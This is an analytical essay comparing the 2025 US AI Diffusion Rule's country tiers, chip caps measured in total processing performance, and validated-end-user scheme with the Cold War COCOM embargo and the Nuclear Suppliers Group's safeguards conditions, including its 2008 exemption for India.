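# The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers compared with COCOM and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

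## What the three systems were and what each tried to prevent

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation, issued in January 2025, on exports of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy the chips almost freely, China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy very few, and all other countries could buy up to a limit. Supplier governments had already treated buyers unequally under two older systems. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) withheld strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China from about 1950 to 1994. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which dates from the 1970s and still meets, sets conditions on nuclear trade so that equipment sold for power stations does not end up in a bomb programme.

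COCOM was, and the NSG is, an agreement among governments whose companies make the controlled goods, with each government carrying it out through its own law. The US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule alone, and the rule applied to chips made in other countries because the factories there use US technology.

### How an export control works

Export controls use a list of items and a list of destinations to determine whether a seller needs an export licence, which is government permission to send a particular item to a particular place or buyer. Weapons are obvious entries on the item list. Dual-use goods are harder because they have both civilian and military uses, such as a computer that can handle payroll or missile tests. Most systems also cover re-export, the sending of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Otherwise, a company in Shanghai could avoid the controls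 by ordering through a company in Kuala Lumpur.

Officials cannot study every shipment with equal care, so regulations contain shortcuts. One is the licence exception, a standing permission that lets qualifying shipments go without an individual licence. The AI chip rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2025), allowed a Japanese company to receive chips in Japan under such an exception once it had signed a certificate restricting their further use and transfer. Another is the presumption of approval or denial, the default decision on an application unless officials see reason to decide otherwise. Officials would have presumed approval for an application to send the same chips to a French company in France, and denial for one to send them to Beijing.

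### COCOM

COCOM grew out of talks among the United States, Britain and France after the Second World War. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, Washington was asking its West European allies to join a coordinated embargo by 1948, and the Berlin crisis, the first Soviet atomic bomb and the proclamation of the People's Republic of China made the talks more urgent. A declassified CIA chronology says officials from six countries met informally in Paris in October 1949 and agreed in January 1950 to set up a permanent committee, while the 1979 chapter says COCOM began operating on 1 January 1950. Membership grew over the following decades, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* lists the members as the NATO allies except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

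COCOM was meant to deny the Communist states goods and technology that would strengthen them militarily. It kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members seldom argued about the first two, but they did argue about the industrial list, which included jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers that Western firms wanted to sell. *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's scholarly history of the committee, also focuses on high technology with possible military uses. Members never settled how much trade they should give up for security. The United States always kept a longer list of its own, and the Europeans pressed to shorten the shared one.

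COCOM was not based on a treaty or an executive agreement, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written understanding had ever existed. Members followed a "gentlemen's agreement" that they had no legal duty to keep and the committee had no power to enforce. They also kept the agreement secret. COCOM did not publish its list, so outsiders had to work out the contents from the national lists that some members published. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, some observers thought that publicity might have forced certain governments to leave, either through pressure at home or because the controls were hard to reconcile with their own laws.

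COCOM's members had to agree unanimously on individual sales as well as on the lists. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its own government to seek a one-time exception. Representatives of all the members met weekly in Paris to consider these requests, and any member could block one by objecting. A British computer sale could therefore fail because the United States objected, provided that Britain kept to the understanding.

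### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has the narrower aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliged its parties to export nuclear material and equipment only under safeguards, the inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nothing goes into weapons. In 1971 a group of exporters formed the Zangger Committee to work out which items trigger this duty. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In its own history, the NSG presents the explosion as proof that countries could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes, though it refers to India only as "a non-nuclear-weapon State".

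The United States proposed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) partly to bring in France, a major supplier that had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Danish Peace Academy's *the Nuclear Suppliers Group / Nucleare leverandørlande*. Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, founded the group, and fifteen belonged by early 1978, when it published its guidelines. China joined in 2004, and the group now has 48 participating governments. Unlike COCOM, an alliance that withheld goods from its adversaries, the NSG has included Cold War adversaries as members from the beginning.

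The 1978 guidelines cover items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment plants. Before such a transfer, the importing government must give formal assurances of peaceful use and promise not to pass the items to a third country without the exporter's consent. This promise is in effect a re-export rule. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a party to the treaty. Much of the programme had relied on buying dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build listed equipment. The suppliers therefore added a second set of guidelines for dual-use items in 1992. Two years later they adopted a more general safeguard, the Non-Proliferation Principle. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *About the NSG* explains that under this principle a supplier should authorise a transfer only when satisfied that it would not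 contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer has signed the right treaties.

Like COCOM, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty. It also has no secretariat or general budget. It decides by consensus, including on whom to admit, and new members must accept both sets of guidelines in full, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. But consensus covers fewer decisions than COCOM's unanimity rule did. Participants agree on the guidelines and the lists, and each government then rules on its own exporters' applications. The group says explicitly that it does not approve or deny exports as a body and has no mechanism for limiting supply. No participant has a formal veto over another's reactor sale. The guidelines are public, so a buyer can read in advance what a supplier will ask for.

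The Nuclear Suppliers Group denies that its guidelines discriminate, pointing out that most participants import nuclear goods themselves and must give the same assurances as outsiders. This is a fair description of the wording, but in practice the burden falls on governments that refuse inspection. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, members are expected to forgo nuclear trade with those governments.

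### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave its main aims in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule was meant to keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, in the United States and closely allied countries. It was also meant to counter "serious circumvention" of existing controls by countries of concern. A third aim, to help American AI spread around the world, was in tension with the first two.

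These aims rested on a judgement about what advanced models might make possible. In the preamble to the rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS officials cited assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The officials feared that AI could help people without specialist training develop chemical or biological weapons, and that it could support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The nuclear suppliers first met after India's test, whereas BIS was acting mostly on harms it expected from future models.

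The worry about circumvention was older. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) traces the rule to 2023, when Washington extended its chip controls from China to several other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Officials suspected that Chinese institutions were renting computing power from foreign data centres, or using shell companies to build their own in countries that could still import chips. Each sale to the newly covered countries then needed a licence, and negotiations were slow. G42, an Emirati technology company, got its chips only after months of talks in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. The administration considered this a success but could not negotiate a similar deal with every country, so it wanted standard terms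 that any government or company could read and meet.

To write such terms, officials needed a unit for counting chips of different makes and speeds. They used total processing performance (TPP), the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power, which multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000, and a shipment of 100 such chips has a total TPP of 1.6 million. Because TPP can be added up across chips, officials could cap a country's total. Carnegie estimates that the cap for most countries was equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips working together, so a cap limits the training that can be done in a country while leaving room for smaller uses. It does much less to prevent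 smuggling, because smugglers can divert chips that were imported well within the cap. To prevent smuggling, the administration relied on licences, reporting duties and security conditions for data centres.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers set during training that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. These controls applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only if training took more than 10^26 operations. Carnegie noted at the time that no existing model reached that threshold.

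These controls would have had little effect if they had covered only goods shipped from the United States, because much of the world's chip manufacturing takes place elsewhere. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Its version for AI chips covered a foreign-made chip, whatever its destination, if the chip was produced with listed US technology or software, or in a plant with a major component produced with them. A chip made on such equipment in Taiwan and sold to a data centre in Brazil would therefore have needed US permission, although it never passed through the United States. A COCOM member could block another country's sale only because the members had agreed to require unanimity, whereas the United States claimed that power without such an agreement.

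The rule was an ordinary federal regulation under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS wrote it and would have ruled on licence applications, and was to review the country limits each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. Foreign governments could comment, like anyone else, and could negotiate assurances in return for a higher limit, but they had no vote. As a federal regulation, the rule bound companies directly, which neither older system did, but one government could also drop it alone. BIS announced in May 2025, under President Trump, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips survived. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to begin complying, so there is almost no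 record of the tiers in use to compare with the decades of practice in COCOM and the NSG.

| | COCOM | Nuclear Suppliers Group | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | Founded 1949–50; ended 1994 | Mid-1970s to the present; guidelines since 1978 | Issued January 2025; not enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| **Who decides** | All members unanimously, on lists and on exceptions for single sales | Participants by consensus on guidelines; each government on its own licences | The US government alone |
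| **What is controlled** | Arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods | Nuclear items and nuclear-related dual-use goods | Advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models |
| **Whom it is aimed at** | The Soviet bloc and China | Any state that might turn civil nuclear imports into weapons | China and other arms-embargoed countries; through limits, most other countries outside the close allies |

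## Deciding which countries belong in which group

Poland joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1978, according to the group's *Participants*, while it was a target of COCOM's embargo. By 2025 it was a NATO ally of the United States, yet BIS left it out of the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. Poland's place varied because each system sorted countries by a different test. COCOM's members separated allies from Communist adversaries, the nuclear suppliers ask whether a buyer accepts inspections, and BIS officials listed the few countries they trusted with large numbers of chips.

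The table names the countries in each group. Its list of nuclear suppliers follows the US regulation in CustomsMobile's *Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1994), as amended, and adds the United States.

| System | Group | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Diffusion Rule** | Tier 1 | United States; Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom |
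| | Tier 2 | All other countries |
| | Tier 3 | Country Group D:5 (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Venezuela, Myanmar and others) and Macau |
| **COCOM, in 1989** | Members | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States |
| | Proscribed destinations | The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies, China, and other Communist states including Mongolia, North Korea and Vietnam |
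| **Nuclear Suppliers Group** | Participating governments | All 27 members of the European Union; the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina; the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, Serbia, Turkey, Ukraine, Belarus and Russia; Kazakhstan, China, Japan and South Korea; Australia and New Zealand; South Africa |
| | Eligible buyers | Non-nuclear-weapon states with full-scope safeguards; the five nuclear-weapon states; India, for inspected civil facilities |

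### How BIS chose its allies

BIS listed 18 destinations besides the United States in supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the export regulations, and gave two criteria for choosing them. The government had to have measures against diversion, the movement of controlled goods to unauthorized buyers. The country also needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. In a later passage on model weights, BIS instead described the second criterion as using AI for activities with significant economic benefits.

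Officials can assess a country's measures against diversion fairly objectively, by reading its export law and checking how often it inspects and prosecutes, but whether it has shared interests is a political judgement. Singapore and Israel would seem to qualify easily under the economic wording, yet neither was on the list. BIS published the names without explaining how any country had met or failed the criteria.

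The list does not match any alliance. Ireland is neutral, Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, and 19 of America's 31 NATO allies are missing. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, divides the 18 into intelligence partners, close Western allies and "semiconductor heavyweights" (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), with some overlap. The heavyweights' inclusion suggests that a country's importance to chip production also counted, although neither criterion mentions it.

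BIS built the bottom group from Country Group D:5, an existing list of countries under US arms embargoes, and added Macau. A country could leave D:5 if Washington lifted its embargo. Countries in neither the top nor the bottom group went into the middle one, so Switzerland and India had the same default status as Yemen.

BIS's explanation of the three groups and its licensing provisions refer to the countries in paragraph (a) of the supplement, to Country Group D:5 and Macau, and to "all other destinations". Neither uses the word "tier". Lawyers and analysts supplied the familiar labels, which vary. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* uses "Tier 1", while Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* uses "Group 1" and "Whitelisted Countries".

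BIS set out no steps for a tier 2 country to join tier 1. It could add a country by amending the regulation, and a government could negotiate assurances in return for a higher cap. CustomsMobile's *Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025) shows that no country had been added to the higher-cap list by July 2025. This is weak evidence that the higher cap was too hard to get, because BIS had announced two months earlier that it would not enforce the rule.

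### The headquarters test

BIS considered both a data centre's location and where its owner was headquartered. If another company controlled the owner, BIS also considered where the ultimate parent was headquartered. This headquarters test was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries, and since 2023 BIS had applied it to companies from China and the other arms-embargoed countries. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to companies from every country except the United States and the 18 listed countries.

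Suppose an Indian company owns a data centre in Germany and wants to place a large order for advanced chips. A German owner could have used the licence exception for allied countries after signing the required certificate. But BIS excluded any firm with a parent outside the listed countries, so the seller would have needed a licence to supply the Indian company.

How officials would have treated the application is less clear, because two clauses of the regulation seem to apply. Under the first, they would presume approval for any export "to or within" a listed country, and Germany is one. The second covers companies whose parent is outside the listed countries, which includes this one because its parent is Indian. For those companies, officials would presume approval only until a country cap ran out, and would then apply a policy of denial. Perkins Coie took the cap to govern "all other exports",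 meaning those the approval clause did not cover, which would favour the data centre. The heading of the cap clause, which refers to "all other destinations", supports the same reading. On either reading, the Indian owner would have needed a licence that a German competitor did not.

A Chinese company that owned a data centre in Germany would have faced a presumption of denial. A German company building in India would have lost the licence exception because of the location, but it could have applied to become a universal validated end user. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), this status was open to companies from the listed countries and gave them a single approval for data centres in many countries. An Indian company could apply only for the national version, which covered one country at a time.

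The test therefore attached a country's status to its companies wherever they operated. If an Emirati investor had bought a French data-centre company outright, that company would have lost access to the exception for its next order, even if its buildings, staff and customers had stayed the same.

### COCOM's adversaries and its cooperating neutrals

COCOM's members agreed to restrict exports to a list of Communist states, called proscribed destinations. They applied no written criteria to buyers, and a Communist country could be left off the list. Yugoslavia stayed off it after breaking with Stalin in 1948 because Western governments wanted to keep the country out of the Soviet bloc.

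China's treatment changed even more with the politics of the time. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, the United States stopped all trade with China and pressed its allies to tighten their controls. In 1952 the allies set up a China Committee alongside COCOM, with an embargo list about 200 items longer than the one for the Soviet bloc. The British objected that the extra controls, known as the "China differential", achieved little because the Soviet Union could legally buy many of the same goods and send them to China by rail. Britain dropped the differential in 1957 and most other members followed, but the United States kept its embargo until the early 1970s.

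By the 1980s the order had reversed, and COCOM treated China more leniently than the Soviet Union. China had become a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, COCOM's members largely stopped granting exceptions for sales to the Soviets but kept granting them for sales to China. In 1985 they agreed that each government could approve sales to China in 27 categories of goods without the usual review in Paris. China was still Communist and a proscribed destination. It had not met any published condition to earn the change and could not count on keeping it. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Western governments stopped any further easing.

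Some countries were neither members of COCOM nor targets of its controls. A company in Vienna or Stockholm could import an American computer and resell it to Moscow, and the Austrian and Swedish governments had made no promise to COCOM to prevent this. In the 1980s, section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act told US officials to license exports to such a country as they did exports to a COCOM member if it agreed to export restrictions comparable in practice to COCOM's. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland obtained this treatment. Their neutrality would have made it awkward to join a Western embargo committee, but they could tighten their own customs and licensing laws.

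Section 5(k) rewarded countries for their export controls, whether or not they were allies. The US government decided whether those controls were good enough, and the benefit applied only to American licences. As the Cold War ended, COCOM's members similarly offered easier access to East European governments that adopted safeguards against diversion, and in 1992 they removed Hungary from the proscribed list altogether.

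### Full-scope safeguards and the exemption for India

A government does not need to belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group to buy from its participants. South Korea, a participant, sold four nuclear power reactors to the United Arab Emirates, which is not one. The main condition of sale is that the buyer accepts full-scope safeguards, which means international inspection of all its nuclear material and facilities, including those it built without foreign help.

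The group adopted this condition at a meeting in Warsaw in 1992. Before then, a supplier could sell a reactor under inspection to a country that had an uninspected plant elsewhere. According to the group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the change followed a recommendation by a committee at the 1990 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's parties, most of them buyers, endorsed the policy in 1995. BIS's list of 18 never had such support from the buying countries.

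The condition applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, because they tested a weapon before 1967. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2000) follows the same division. Its basic principles cover transfers to "any non-nuclear-weapon State", and only the controls on retransfer cover every state. A supplier can therefore sell France a reactor without asking for inspections of French weapons plants, but France may not pass on sensitive items freely. No other country can join the five because the qualifying date has passed.

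India had nuclear weapons but had tested too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it refused to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. To meet the 1992 condition, it would have had to open its weapons programme to inspectors. The United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation in July 2005, and three years later the United States brought a draft exemption to the other suppliers. They adopted it by consensus on 6 September 2008, according to the *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

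The statement from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) begins with what India had undertaken to do:

- separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones in phases, and declare the civil ones to the IAEA;
- place those civil facilities under an IAEA safeguards agreement, which the agency's board had approved on 1 August 2008;
- sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for the civil facilities;
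- refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without it, and support efforts to limit its spread;
- run an effective national system of export controls;
- bring its control lists into line with the group's and follow the group's guidelines;
- continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and work towards a treaty banning the production of material for weapons.

In return, participants could sell India listed nuclear items for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, although the guidelines otherwise require full-scope safeguards. They could sell dual-use goods on the same terms. All the other conditions still applied, including the special restraints on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Participants would tell one another at each plenary meeting which transfers they had approved. The group's chair would consult India about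 changes to the guidelines, but India gained no vote.

The statement allowed any participant to request consultations if it thought circumstances required them, and the group would then meet and follow its ordinary procedure. A new Indian nuclear test would not automatically end trade. India's military facilities stayed closed to inspectors.

In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), India's prime minister welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) said the decision violated the treaty's rules and accused the United States of pressuring six governments that had opposed it. The suppliers obtained real commitments from India, but they exempted India by name and published no general standard. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and remains outside the treaty, therefore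 could not have claimed the same terms by making the same seven promises.

### Is a condition fairer than a list?

When a condition is published, a government knows what it must do and can expect equal treatment once it has done it. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had all run nuclear activities outside full inspection, and South Africa had built bombs. After they accepted full-scope safeguards, they could buy nuclear goods on the ordinary terms, and all three joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group between 1994 and 1996. Domestic political change probably mattered more to these decisions than access to imports, but the condition gave each new government a clear way to change its standing. BIS gave Poland and Singapore no comparable way to change their tier.

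The suppliers also seem to follow their condition in most cases. The group says in the IAEA circular that few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have been refused listed items, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. Outsiders cannot check these proportions because the group has not published statistics on them.

Suppliers can still exercise political judgement, because the Non-Proliferation Principle lets them refuse a buyer that meets the formal conditions. They have also added conditions for the most dangerous technology, enrichment and reprocessing. Under the July 2011 guidelines published by the IAEA (2011), a country seeking this technology must, among other criteria, belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not be in serious breach of its safeguards agreement, and have reported to the United Nations on its export controls. A country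 that has been in breach can become eligible again if the IAEA's board or the Security Council later finds adequate assurances of peaceful purpose. India has not joined the treaty, so it cannot meet all the criteria.

The exemption for India and the permanent status of the five weapon states are the best evidence against calling the nuclear system fair. A condition is fair only to the extent that suppliers are willing to apply it to countries they want as partners. Still, the 1992 rule has lasted more than three decades with only one country exempted by name, and it remains the standard for nearly all other buyers.

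Conditions are not clearly more stable than lists. COCOM's division between members and the Soviet Union lasted for four decades because the threat behind it lasted. BIS stopped enforcing its list four months after issuing it, following a change of president, and a condition in the same regulation would have fallen just as quickly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule protects the nuclear condition by preventing any single government from repealing it for the whole group.

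A condition for chips would also need someone to verify it. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium and check seals at known sites, but no international agency counts AI chips in data centres. BIS could more easily have turned its diversion criterion into a condition, because a country's export laws, inspections and prosecutions are documented.

### Poland, the Baltic states and the case for a short list

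Harithas objected most sharply to the placement in tier 2 of partners that had supported American security policy. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been among Ukraine's strongest backers after the Russian invasion. Greece and Portugal, long-standing NATO members, were also in tier 2. Harithas inferred that Washington had applied an unofficial "secondary filter", favoring allies whose re-export controls and enforcement matched its own. This fits the diversion criterion, but BIS did not say which of these countries had weak controls.

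The Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* reports that Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called his country's placement in tier 2 a bad signal to a loyal ally. An Israeli embassy official complained that Israel's placement misrepresented its relationship with the United States. The rule did demote Poland and the Baltic states, which had been able to buy chips freely, but it would have eased access for some other tier 2 countries. CSIS points out that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them place small orders without one.

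Harithas warned that Tier 2 governments could slowly drift away from American suppliers, but did not expect them to defect to China. They would buy all the chips they were allowed, then pool money for less advanced chips of their own and build on open models, many of them Chinese. Harithas argued that these countries could tolerate being behind in AI, but that forbidding them to catch up would cause lasting resentment.

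The same paper gives reasons why any drift would have been slow. Huawei's chips were one to two generations behind Nvidia's, and China could not make enough even for itself. BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody can observe how tier 2 buyers would have responded. Harithas also wrongly predicted that the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule. The argument about resentment does not depend on that forecast, but it is still a prediction about incentives.

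There is a serious case for keeping the trusted group small. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would confine the most advanced AI to a small club of US allies. BIS argued that every export carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to an allied country with strong controls. Large shipments can also enter any country on the list without an individual licence, so one government with too few inspectors can weaken the arrangement for everyone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warned in April 2025 that smuggling was already giving China advanced chips and eroding the American lead.

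This argument supports leaving out countries with weak enforcement. It does less to explain why the rule put European Union members in different tiers, since most dual-use goods move between them without a licence. A German firm that sent its chips to Poland without permission would still have broken US law, but customs officers would not normally have stopped the shipment at the border.

Harithas proposed publishing "graduation requirements" or, failing that, creating an intermediate tier for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to strengthen their enforcement. Section 5(k) had done much the same for Switzerland and Austria in the 1980s. A comparable provision in 2025 would have let BIS start with a short list and add countries as their governments improved their controls. It would also have required BIS to tell Poland which controls it lacked.

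## Setting how much each group may receive

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Polish company could have bought AI chips in three ways: through an exception for small orders, under a licence that counted against Poland's national cap, or as an approved national validated end user. It could also have rented computing power from an American or allied cloud company with a data centre in Poland.

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), so the number of chips allowed depended on the chip model. Analysts usually convert the limits to H100s, the Nvidia chips that were then standard for AI work. According to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the H100 has the same processing speed as the later H200, which performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying that by eight gives both chips a TPP of 15,832.

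The limits did not apply to slower chips. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also had high performance for their size. Nvidia designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400, to stay under the US thresholds for China. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that a tier 2 country could import H20s without using any of its cap.

### Small orders

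A buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau could receive 26,900,000 TPP of chips in a calendar year without a licence, equivalent to 1,699 H100s. At the prices CSIS used, these would have cost about $42 million. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell within this limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

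The seller had to ship to the buyer without using a distributor and obtain a certificate that the buyer was still within its annual limit. The seller also had to notify BIS before shipping about 200 H100s or more. BIS treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by ordering through several offices.

But unrelated companies each had their own allowance, and none of these chips counted against the country cap. Ten companies that used their full allowances for three years would have received a total of 807 million TPP, slightly more than their country's cap.

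### The country cap

For a larger order, the seller would have needed a licence. BIS would have presumed approval until the chips licensed for that country from 2025 to 2027 totalled 790,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. It would then have applied a policy of denial.

Sellers had to attach a purchase order to each application, and licences generally lasted one year. These conditions would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's cap for chips it might never buy. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country.

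That total left out several kinds of chips:

- those exported before 2025;
- those sold under the exception for small orders;
- those bought by validated end users;
- those that a private manufacturer or warehouse held under a separate exception before sending them on to customers.

The cap limited the stock of chips in a country, so chips that broke, went missing or moved abroad would have stopped counting towards it. A data centre could then have replaced them.

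A government could as much as double its country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s), by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips. The White House described broader agreements that would also align the country's clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States.

BIS expected the basic cap to let tier 2 buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The margin below the frontier was not large. One owner running 50,000 H100s in a single cluster at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would have performed 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS controlled the weights of closed models trained with more operations than that. The cap could keep a country behind the frontier only if several owners split the chips or leading developers moved on to much bigger clusters.

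### Validated end users

A company that needed more could apply to become a national validated end user, with its own allowance in one country. BIS set that allowance at 633 million TPP for the first quarter of 2025 and raised it every quarter, to 5.064 billion in 2027. From the second quarter of 2026, each quarterly increase was slightly larger than a country's three-year cap.

BIS aimed to keep these companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. But it set no limit on how many companies could qualify in a country. Two approved firms in Warsaw could together have held about 640,000 H100s by 2027 without using any of Poland's cap. For large buyers, the country cap therefore mostly limited companies that BIS had not approved.

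To be approved, a data centre had to meet the US government's strictest standard security requirements for civilian cloud services and have an outside assessor attest to this every year. Its server rooms could have no windows, and it needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The owner had to remove any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, give BIS a list of its customers, and explain how it would verify that the chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested, for example, timing how quickly a chip responded to signals from nearby secure servers.

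The rule was inconsistent about whether the company's government also had to reach an agreement with the United States. Under one passage, officials "may" seek assurances before approving an applicant, but the detailed guidelines made an arrangement between the governments a condition of eligibility. Approved companies needed separate permission to train a model above the 10^26 threshold outside the United States and the 18 listed allies.

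Universal validated end users all came from the United States or the listed allies. Each had to keep at least 75% of its total AI computing power in those countries and could place no more than 7% in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

Suppose an American cloud company owned one million controlled chips, all of the same model. It would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and the listed allies combined. It could have put up to 250,000 in tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full amount. If it had put 70,000 in Poland, a tier 2 country, they would not have counted against Poland's cap, even though they would have exceeded it on their own.

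These percentages roughly matched where data centres already were. CSIS cites estimates from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that the United States had over half of the world's AI data centre capacity and tier 1 as a whole had more than three-quarters. The 7% limit could still affect companies planning to build heavily in one country. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected this to put the company over the limit.

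The table converts the fixed limits into rounded counts of chips from three Nvidia generations. The GB300 was Nvidia's leading product in 2025. Nvidia scheduled Rubin for the second half of 2026. Lockwood lists Rubin's speed as 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 140,000.

| Limit | TPP | H100 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 450 | 190 |
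| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 13,200 | 5,600 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | 26,300 | 11,300 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 26,400 | 11,300 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 | 71,200 | 30,500 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 | 84,400 | 36,200 |

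### How COCOM and the nuclear suppliers limited trade

COCOM also used quotas in its early years. Its members embargoed industrial goods on International List I, allowed limited sales of those on List II, and monitored trade in those on List III. Their quotas applied to the Soviet bloc, whereas BIS applied its caps to countries that included NATO allies and reserved a presumption of denial for U.S. adversaries.

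In later decades COCOM relied more on performance thresholds and exceptions for particular sales. A member government could approve sales of slower computers itself, but had to submit sales of faster ones to the committee in Paris. The members could then consider who wanted the computers and why, and attach conditions, but a buyer could not know in advance how many it would get. BIS's published country cap would have been more predictable, at least until other companies in the same country had used it up.

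The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets no national quotas. A country that accepts full-scope safeguards can order any number of reactors if it finds a willing supplier. The group's guidelines have an exception similar to BIS's for small orders. They don't cover minor shipments of nuclear material, such as less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium to one country in a year.

The suppliers are much stricter about enrichment and reprocessing. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, and a reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used fuel. Besides the criteria for buyers adopted in 2011, the guidelines ask suppliers to encourage alternatives to purely national plants, such as multinational ones. A buyer must agree not to enrich uranium above 20% in a supplied plant, or in one based on supplied technology, without the supplier's consent. Suppliers should also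 avoid, as far as practicable, sharing the design and manufacturing knowledge that would let the buyer build copies.

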